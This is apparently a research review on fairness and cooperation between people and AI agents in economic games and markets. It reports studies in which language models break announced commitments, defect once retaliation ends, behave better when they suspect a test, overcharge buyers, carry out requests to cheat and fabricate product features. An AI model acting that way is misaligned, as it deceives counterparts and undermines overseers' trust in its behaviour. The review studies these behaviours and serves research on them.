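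Karpus and colleagues found that players were after money rather than the pleasure of beating a machine. In their game, betraying a cooperative partner put a player ahead of the partner but earned the player 50 points instead of 100. The cooperation rate was 80% with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could be chance. In another game, players who exploited a kind partner felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. This fits the theory of guilt aversion, since a player who thinks an AI expects nothing would not feel they were disappointing it.

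*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in mid-2021, with the earlier American players. In the trust game, 66% of Japanese trustees shared with a human and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI.

The researchers write in their abstract that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, but their evidence is too weak to show this. The ten-point gap in the trust game could be real or due to chance. They calculate that the two games together had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They have better evidence that the gap is *smaller* in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game.

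Japanese players who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did so (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to think of robots as having feelings, but this is speculation, and comparing two countries can't show which of their many differences matters. They cite research that found exploitation in the United Kingdom as well.

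People may also exploit an AI less if it insists on fairness than if it always cooperates. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds, knowing whether that partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to be fair about as often as with humans, but less often with agents designed to be selfish or to cooperate.

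The messages may also have helped. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites an experiment by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) in which communication raised cooperation with LLMs in one-shot games. The AI in the American and Japanese experiments couldn't communicate.

### Who gets the AI's money

Nobody received the AI's points in the Japanese experiment or in the first American ones, so the trustees who kept everything took money from no one. In the experiment with ChatGPT, a real person lost out, and people held back much less:

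| Experiment | Who received the AI's earnings | Trustee's choice: with a human, with an AI | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma: with a human, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | Nobody | 75%, 34% shared | 49%, 36% |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | Nobody | 66%, 56% shared | 41%, 42% |
| Dvorak and colleagues, online | A real participant | 2.55, 2.35 returned out of 6 | 56%, 49% |

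When a person was behind the AI, trustees returned only 8% less than they did to a human who had made their own decision. This fits other research, cited in the Japanese study, in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its payoff went to another human. But the experiments also differ in country, year and design. And when Karpus and colleagues told some Americans that the AI earned money for an institution, those participants still exploited it in the trust game. Perhaps an institution is too remote for people to feel much sympathy for it.

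People are slightly less generous even to a real person when an AI decides for that person. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered 4.81 out of 10 when the other person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond for them. The 0.28 drop is more than five times the rise in what responders demanded. Proposers may have offered less because they guessed that ChatGPT would accept less, which it did. But they also said that they cared less about equality when an AI decided, although the same person would get the money either way.

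To test whether people resent someone who leaves such a decision to a machine, Dvorak and colleagues let some participants choose whether to delegate, while for others chance decided whether the AI took over. People were about as generous in both cases. If raters disapprove of delegation, as the British ratings may indicate, people don't seem to act on it.

Participants also treated the AI no better when it was personalised to the person it represented than when it was the standard version. That person had answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT then decided as someone with those preferences. Participants may not have believed that the AI matched the person, since on average they doubted that it represented the person adequately.

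### When people don't know that an AI is deciding

People who know they face an AI are slightly more guarded than with a human, though their own treatment of it changes more. In the largest experiment they trusted it less, and British raters were a little less tolerant of its low offers. But they hardly demanded more from it, and the American and Japanese players didn't predict significantly less cooperation.

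This extra caution disappears if nobody discloses the AI. Some of Dvorak and colleagues' participants knew that the other person might have delegated to an AI but couldn't find out. They thought that others were likely to delegate, and people did delegate 41% of such decisions, but these participants still behaved as they would have with a human.

They could have allowed for the possibility. The researchers combined all of a person's choices into an index of how much they benefited the players, which averaged 0.69 towards a human and 0.65 towards an AI. Someone who gave the AI a 41% chance and adjusted accordingly would score

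0.69 − (0.41 × 0.04) ≈ 0.67.

The actual average was 0.71, so a general suspicion that AI might be involved seems to offer little protection, although the adjustment is small.

People mostly can't tell ChatGPT's decisions from a human's by looking at the decisions alone. Another 647 people were offered a bonus for telling them apart, and they did no better than chance in four of the five games. In the fifth, the prisoner's dilemma, they were right 56% of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated. When they could also read a short justification of each decision, they beat chance in four games, since ChatGPT's reasons sounded more technical. These decisions came from a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may be harder to spot.

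People who use an AI have some reason to keep quiet about it. Participants delegated slightly more often when the other side couldn't find out (41% of the time, against 38%). They also rated secret delegation slightly more appropriate than open delegation (2.60 against 2.48 on a scale from 0 to 4), so people who don't mention the AI may not feel they are hiding anything.

Nobody in these experiments paid recipients to guess what an LLM would give them in a dictator game, so there are no such guesses to compare with those from Valencia or La Paz. When Niszczota and Antoniou collected norm ratings, they told every rater who or what had made the decision, and nobody has yet used their method to measure how appropriate people find it to hide an AI's involvement.

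Dvorak and colleagues' participants also knew that they might be facing an AI, and were not told between games what the other side had decided. In ordinary bargaining, people may never consider that they could be dealing with an AI, or may find out only after the deal. Experimenters could have an LLM divide money with a group of recipients, tell half of them afterwards that it had done so, and then pay everyone to predict how much the next human stranger will give. If the informed recipients predicted smaller amounts than the others, learning about the LLM would have made them more suspicious of people as well as machines.

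## How language models behave in games without punishment

People tend to predict that an AI will cooperate about as much as a person would. Many language models are more generous than a person in a dictator game, where selfishness goes unpunished. In other games, though, some models stop cooperating as soon as the other player can no longer retaliate. A small change in the instructions can also make the same model much more generous.

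### Language models as dictators

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models divide sums such as $10 with another participant. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 3 mini, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, most of them small or already superseded when the paper appeared. Because a model's answer can vary with the phrasing and from run to run, the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times.

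Most models typically split the money equally. When they didn't, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Only Qwen leaned towards keeping more. People playing the dictator game give 28% on average, and many give nothing, so most of these models were more generous. The paper plots the divisions without stating averages, so it's hard to say by how much.

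The researchers then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. Longer prompts from real products sometimes mattered a lot. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. (The paper contradicts itself about Llama, which it also lists among the models that hardly changed.)

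Gemini gave away far more when the money was labelled "BTC" than when it was labelled "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. It also gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to half whatever the amount or unit. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing sadness made models that reason before answering give more as dictators, but had mixed effects on other models.

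People who deal with an AI agent usually can't see its system prompt, so even if they know that the underlying model normally splits money equally, they can't be sure that this agent will.

### Similar reasoning, different cooperation

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, giving each the same prompts and no system prompt. Scores differed little between models, typically by about 6% of the average for coordination and 11% for strategic reasoning about opponents.

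Across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability.

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models and rose across Google's. Among OpenAI's small Mini models, it fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5). But among the larger ones, it fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between versions 2.0 and 3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). Cooperation therefore changes a lot between versions, but not in a steady direction, so a business that found its agent cooperative would need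 to check again after an update.

Some of the differences may come from the opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated only 39.8% of the time, but it mostly played other language models, while Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Haiku's opponents had cooperated in about half of the previous rounds, and Opus's in 72%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after an opponent's cooperation and 5.1% after a defection. If its opponents had been as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated in about

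(0.72 × 68.5%) + (0.28 × 5.1%) ≈ 51%

of rounds after the first, instead of 37%. Opus would still be ahead, at about 68%. Opus also deserves some credit for its opponents' behaviour, since tit-for-tat cooperates with players who cooperate. Opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had.

A cooperative model isn't necessarily easy to bargain with. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50%, close to the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In another game, two models each demanded a share of 100 tokens and got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. Demands ranged from 32% to 51% and weren't clearly related to how often the model cooperated elsewhere. A greedy player risks ending up with nothing in both games, so moderate offers and demands may only reflect caution. The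 comparison also included a dictator game, which removes that risk, but Affonso doesn't report its results.

### The last round

A model may cooperate in a repeated game because cheating would provoke retaliation. In the final round, retaliation is impossible, so a player who cares only about its own score should defect. Affonso told the models in advance how many rounds there would be, and found very different behaviour at the end:

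| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro looked almost as cooperative as Claude Opus 4.6 until the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini builds trust and then exploits it.

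Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round probably reflects reciprocity. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round if about six in ten opponents had cooperated in the round before. So it seems to have kept repaying cooperation even though it no longer had anything to gain. Affonso acknowledges that Claude may not have worked out that the last round was different.

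Affonso notes that people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. That rate isn't fairly comparable with Claude's, because those people played other people, many of whom had already stopped cooperating, whereas some of Claude's opponents were programmed to cooperate to the end.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The models played scripted counterparts that had a good, bad or unknown reputation and displayed emotions through pictures of faces. Some counterparts played generously, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Over the whole game, the three newest models cooperated about equally, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 56.7%, GPT-5.2 at 54.4% and Gemini 3 at 52.3%.

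The models' average cooperation rates did not reveal how differently they would act in the last round with a generous counterpart. In that round, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the counterpart had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often with a counterpart whose expressions had been friendly.

Gemini behaved differently in the two experiments. In the first, it never cooperated in the last round, while in the second, in some cases it always did. The second experiment gave Gemini a reputation and a face to respond to, lasted twice as long, and asked it to explain every decision. Any of these differences might have changed its behaviour. The result is another reason to doubt that a model has one fixed level of fairness.

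### Contributing to a common pot

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model play a public goods game with 20 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens per round, and each token it contributed to the common pot returned 0.32 tokens to it. The prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings.

When the agents couldn't communicate and nobody could punish them, their average contributions were:

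| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Rounds in which agents gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.44 | 64% |
| Grok 3 | 1.52 | 16% |
| Qwen Plus | 0.00 | 0% |

Claude and GPT-4o gave almost exactly half, the same share that most models give as dictators, even though the two games are quite different. They may have been following a rule of thumb instead of working out what was best for themselves or the group. The figures are also unstable. When the researchers repeated the no-communication game in another experiment, Gemini's figure fell from 96% to 55.5% and Grok's from 16% to 4.5%.

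Punishment may have added very little to Grok's and Qwen's cooperation, because agents with a manager who could punish them could also send each other messages. Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 95% with messages alone, and to 100% with a manager as well. Qwen's reached 62% with messages alone and 56–76% with a manager as well. According to the paper's abstract, Grok becomes fully cooperative once a manager can punish it, but that increase from 16% to 100% includes the effect of messages.

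A better test comes from groups that mixed five of the six models and could always communicate. Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the groups that included Qwen, and by 0.5 points in the one group without it. When Qwen and Grok were both present, they drifted towards contributing nothing by the final round. So the threat of punishment seemed to matter, but mainly for particular models. The researchers ran only five trials of each version and didn't estimate how much the results vary by chance.

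### Announcing one thing and doing another

A player can also be unfair by lying about what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. Each of ten rounds had three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will tell the others.
2. The agents announce their intended actions in turn.
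3. Each agent chooses its real action. Everyone then sees all the actions and payoffs.

An agent breaks its word if its action differs from its announcement. Shi and colleagues count the lie as planned if the private plan had already named a different action from the announcement. The table shows how often agents broke their word when all five used the same model:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
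|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (diners split the bill equally) | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Shared lake (too large a catch leaves everyone with nothing) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (everyone loses unless someone volunteers) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
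| Weakest link (the lowest effort determines everyone's reward) | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Nearly all the lies in the diner's dilemma were planned, but only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's lies in the volunteer's dilemma were. Shi and colleagues attribute a range of 0% to 98.6% to a single model, but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Claude was always honest in the weakest-link game, but honesty was easy there because everyone does best if all five players make the greatest effort, and nobody gains by misleading the others.

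The experiment may have encouraged lying. In the prompt, the researchers told agents to maximise their payoff and asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say, which suggests that the two could differ. A written plan is also text generated by the model, as the researchers point out, and may not reveal how the model reached its decision.

Models that stopped lying didn't necessarily become fairer. In the diner's dilemma, five agents announce what they will order, then place their orders and split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to each agent and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If only one agent orders the expensive dish, everyone pays $3.20, so that agent gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. Everyone would gain $3 if all five ordered the cheap dish, and $2 if all five ordered the expensive one. Claude agents always broke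 their word in the first round and did so only 6% of the time in the second, but their average earnings stayed at about $2, so they were still ordering the expensive dish and had mostly stopped hiding it. Llama agents earned $2.99 while breaking their word almost every time, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both became more honest, but only Claude also became more generous. Each agent had 5 tokens, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5, so an average contribution of *c* produced average earnings of

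5 − *c* + 1.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*.

In the last round, Claude agents earned 6.07, which means they contributed about 2.1 tokens each. GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 and contributed almost nothing.

When different models played the diner's dilemma together, some earned much more than others. A single Llama among four Claudes earned $0.02 per round, while the Claudes earned $2.62 each. A single Claude among four Llamas earned $5.99, while the Llamas earned $1.95 each. A player who orders the expensive dish earns $5 more than one at the same table who orders the cheap dish, so the $2.60 gap in the first group means the Claudes ordered the expensive dish 52 percentage points more often than the Llama did.

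Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as nonbinding. This may explain some of the gains, but lying can't account for all of them. When Claude announced last among four Llamas, its deception rate was only 15%, yet it earned $5.54 to their $1.98, mostly because the Llamas kept ordering the cheap dish. Llama didn't always earn less, either. When two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas earned $2.85 more than the GPTs.

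### Telling a model that it is being watched

All of these repeated games reveal what each player did, or at least the group's total contribution. To test whether models are fair only when observed, experimenters would have to vary only whether a model is told that its choice will become known, and such experiments are hard to find.

In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, Claude's deception rate rose from 0% to 2.0% when punishment became anonymous, GPT-4o's from 0% to 2.4% and Grok's from 0% to 4.3%, while DeepSeek's stayed at zero. They interpret this as an effect of accountability, and call DeepSeek the only model whose honesty doesn't seem to depend on being watched. But the anonymous version hid who had done the punishing, while the manager could still see every agent's contribution. The changes are also only a few percentage points, which five trials can't reliably distinguish from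 chance.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas (2026) changed what language models were told about their audience in 100 debates. The variety of their vocabulary increased by about 24–25% when they were told they were being monitored and by 18% when they had a passive audience. This suggests that models can respond to the mention of an observer, but it doesn't show that they would choose a fairer division.

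Researchers could test a model's fairness directly by giving it 50 euros to divide and changing one sentence of the prompt, so that the recipient either learns the total or believes it is 10 euros. If the model gives less when the recipient is misinformed, its fairness depends on what the recipient knows.

### Why generosity in a textbook game is weak evidence

A model may recognise the dictator game. Researchers often use almost identical wording, and both *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tell the model that its "role is to decide how to divide $100" with another player. The second paper's prompt begins with "Hi, let's play a game". Economists have written about this game for decades, so a model has probably seen many descriptions of it and of the answer that people approve of. Einwiller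 and colleagues suggest that models may default to fairness as a safe answer. An even split may therefore reflect what people think one ought to do rather than what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation.

Recognizing a game can also make a model look selfish. In the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a rational player defects in the last round, and GPT-5.2 may have been repeating that solution. Older models may not have understood the incentives. De Melo and colleagues also ran a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other one does. The newer models always cooperated, but Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did so only about 60% of the time, so their defections in other games may not have been selfish.

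A model also loses nothing by being generous. In Krupka and Weber's formula, a dictator who places no value on the money makes the most appropriate choice even if they care about the norm only slightly. A model with no use for $10 could therefore give half away without caring much about fairness, but it might behave differently when something it was trained to pursue is at stake.

Researchers can give a model a stake by telling it to maximise its earnings, as Shi and Seyedin and their colleagues did. A selfish choice may then show only that the model follows instructions, so the generous choices are more interesting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave away half of their tokens despite this instruction, although they may have misjudged what would earn the most.

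Finally, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and can behave better when they do. A numbered round with an anonymous player and a table of payoffs looks very much like a test, so a model could be fairer in such a game than in an ordinary negotiation.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss than their average generosity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the same instructions, imaginary points and generous counterparts, yet one always cooperated in the last round and the other always defected. Perhaps one was more likely to suspect a test or recall the textbook answer. Even so, a person who expected the same treatment from both would have been wrong about one of them.

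## How an AI agent can gain from unfairness that its counterpart cannot see

When nobody can punish an AI agent, how it treats people may depend on which model it runs on and what its principal has told it to do. Whether it gains from being unfair depends largely on how likely somebody is to notice.

### When unfairness pays

Economists usually model cheating by comparing the gain with the expected penalty, an approach that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) traces to Gary Becker's work on crime. An unfair act pays if

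*g* > *pS* + *m*,

where *g* is the gain, *p* is the probability that somebody detects the unfairness, *S* is the penalty and *m* is the internal cost. For a person, *m* is the value in money of guilt, a dislike of lying or the discomfort of breaking a norm.

Suppose an agent can gain $2.68 by being unfair and the penalty is $50. The $2.68 is what a stronger model earned per sale over a weaker one in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded people's belongings. If the agent has no internal cost, unfairness stops paying only when

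*p* > 2.68/50 ≈ 5.4%.

If the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $268.

This assumes that the agent keeps the $2.68 even when caught. If it must return the money, a detection probability of 2.68/(2.68 + 50) ≈ 5.1% is enough. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, derives both versions and treats the stricter one as the safer basis for setting penalties. Both assume a single decision by someone who cares only about the average result. People who dislike risk are easier to deter, but lies are harder to deter when their benefits last beyond one transaction.

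When detection is impossible, *pS* is zero however large the penalty is, so only *m* can stop the agent. Hidden unfairness, such as offering half of a sum the agent has understated, comes close to this case.

In an AI, *m* is the largest gain the model will pass up to be fair, whether or not it feels anything. Training produces this disposition, and the principal's instructions can strengthen or weaken it.

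### A price gap that nobody noticed

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents based on Claude then did all the haggling without checking back with them. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange their belongings.

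Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without telling people which one would count. In the real run and one of the others, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Nobody knew about this difference until they completed a survey.

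From all 782 deals in the four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item (*p* = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less when buying it (*p* = 0.015). These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

People rated the fairness of deals made by the two models almost identically, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 means fair. But averages on such a scale can hide perceived unfairness. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, someone who felt cheated both when buying and when selling would give one high rating and one low one, which would cancel out in the average.

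The other survey results don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. People rated their satisfaction with Opus's deals only 0.22 points out of 7 higher than with Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, which could also be chance. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

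Getting a better price isn't cheating. Nobody is entitled to a bike for $38, the weaker agents were free to refuse, and Anthropic doesn't report that Opus lied to get its prices. The price estimates could also overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive.

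The experiment still measures how large a loss people can overlook. Haiku's users lost $2.68, more than a tenth of the average price, apparently without noticing. They might also have missed a loss of the same size if an agent had deceived them, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

Patients and car owners often have to trust the seller to tell them what they need, and may be unable to judge the service even afterwards. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) created such a market, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all four sellers and all four buyers.

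Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only small ones. The seller can also charge the higher price after giving the cheap treatment. A seller who does this to a buyer with a big problem saves 4, and the buyer loses 10.

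The table compares 16-round markets in which buyers couldn't recognise a seller from an earlier round. The human results come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter that used nearly the same set-up.

| Sellers | Cheap treatment for a big problem | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, given no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 99.4% |
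| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% |

In terms of the detection condition, one sentence about fairness raised *m* from below 4 to above 4 in almost every case. Little else restrained the sellers. A buyer whose big problem remained unsolved could work out what had happened, but she couldn't avoid that seller in the next round. Overcharging was harder to spot, because either treatment fixes a small problem.

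GPT-5.1 may not be this exploitative by default. Erlei and Meub prompted it to play a participant, stay in character and "find a strategy to play this game", which could suggest that the point was to win. They also tested only one model. But a business might well give its sales agent similar instructions, and the human sellers were also far from honest.

### How delegation makes dishonesty easier

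A person who uses an agent has an internal cost of their own, and delegation can weaken it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with private die rolls. Participants rolled ten times and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways. The results were nearly the same in two experiments with 597 and 801 people:

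| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out how to cheat, without spelling out the lie as they would have to in a rule such as "if I roll a one, report a six". Köbis and colleagues suggest that this spares people from seeing themselves as dishonest. It is a form of moral wiggle room, much like declining to look at what a recipient will get.

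The dial may make people look more dishonest than they are, since someone who chose a middle setting might not have seen it as a request to lie. But changing its labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results. The stakes were also tiny. Honest reports of ten rolls earned 35 cents on average and the maximum was 60, so cheating gained people at most about 25 cents on average.

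The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About 25% asked for some cheating, and participants were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask another person. But in this experiment and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, although obeying would have earned them more. The four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

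Of every 100 people who wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about 15 said they were asking for full cheating. About four to six of them would get it from human agents, and about 14 would get it from the language models. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all four and may refuse more often.

The tax task is closer to an unfair division than the die rolls are, because undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. In the tax task, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, intending machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%. Neither task involved bargaining, so we can only infer that people would be equally willing to let an agent mislead someone in a negotiation.

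Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent based on its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. If businesses similarly choose agents based on how much money each one makes, they could end up with unfair agents without asking for unfairness.

### How an AI agent differs from one unfair person

People already take advantage of hidden information, and an AI agent could make the problem worse because it can deal with far more people. Nobody has measured this in a real market, so what follows is mostly inference.

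A gain of $2.68 isn't worth much effort to someone who sells one bike, but an agent that gains $2.68 on each of 10,000 deals earns an extra $26,800. If somebody detects 1% of these deals and the agent pays a $50 penalty for each, it loses about $5,000 and keeps about $21,800. Each victim has lost too little to investigate. If finding out the truth takes $10 worth of time, a buyer does better to let it go, even if she is certain that she was cheated out of $2.68.

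An agent may also know more than its counterpart. A seller's agent that handles thousands of deals can learn what similar items sell for and which buyers accept the first offer, while most buyers see only their own transaction. The GPT-5.1 sellers had just one private fact about each buyer and used it almost every time. Giving the buyer her own agent may not help much. Erlei and Meub's buyers were also GPT-5.1, and they judged sellers mainly by how low their prices were and largely ignored whether those prices gave the seller a reason to cheat.

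Copies of a model can also share a disposition. Suppose 1,000 human sellers make ten deals each, and 40% of them are unfair whenever they can hide it. Buyers get about 4,000 unfair deals, and someone who leaves a bad seller will probably find a better one. If copies of one model make all 10,000 deals, nearly all of them could be unfair, or nearly none. Changing sellers wouldn't help a buyer who keeps meeting the same model. This weakens the competition for partners that may have made fairness worthwhile among people.

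The GPT-5.1 markets give some support to this. Human sellers cheated often but not always, while GPT-5.1's cheating rates were mostly close to zero or 100%, depending on its objective. Business was also more concentrated in the GPT-5.1 markets. A typical human seller with any customers had 1.5, while a typical GPT-5.1 seller with no set objective had three of the four possible buyers. Real agents would vary more than these sellers because their principals would give them different instructions.

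Identical copies also have an advantage, because a developer who corrects a model's unfairness can correct it in every copy, while correcting one person leaves others unchanged. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

### Why rules can't name every case

Any list of unfair acts that an agent must avoid is bound to have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are almost never complete, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify some facts. The paper argues that the same is true of the goals that designers give to AI systems.

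They use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, and nobody mentioned vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the terms that the contract leaves out. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or damage her reputation if she broke it, and she would probably feel guilty.

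Most of what fills these gaps fails when unfairness is hidden. If nobody can tell that the agent broke an implied term, a court can't enforce it and the breach can't hurt the agent's reputation. Of the things that keep the worker away from the vase, only guilt remains, and a machine may have no equivalent.

Adding rules helps only with cases somebody has thought of. Suppose a principal forbids an agent to lie about how much money there is to divide. The agent can still offer 5 euros out of 50 and say nothing about the total. If the principal then requires the agent to state the total, it could first deduct 40 euros as "costs" and offer half of the remaining 10. Each new rule prevents one method, and an agent with no disposition to be fair can look for another.

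Rewarding what is easy to measure can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to tell customers that they need repairs when they don't. The shop can count repairs but can't easily check diagnoses. Economists who have studied this problem conclude that weakening the reward for the measurable task is sometimes better. A company that judges its sales agent only by profit per deal has the same problem, and might do better to reward profit less strongly.

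### Training and instructing agents to be fair

If rules have gaps and detection fails, an obvious remedy is to raise *m* by giving the agent a disposition to be fair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can write a community's norms into a machine, because norms vary too much with circumstances. For example, it is right to break the vase when the boxes hold urgent medical supplies. They instead propose building AI that can work out what the people around it would consider acceptable, much as the human worker does.

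Simple instructions have had mixed results. Telling GPT-5.1 to care only about fairness nearly eliminated cheating. But *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions to be honest largely failed in a simulation where four language models wrote product listings for competing merchants. The models saw some of a product's true features and could add others. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of what they added was false, even though they had been told to be honest. They still fabricated a good deal under each of six different wordings of the instruction.

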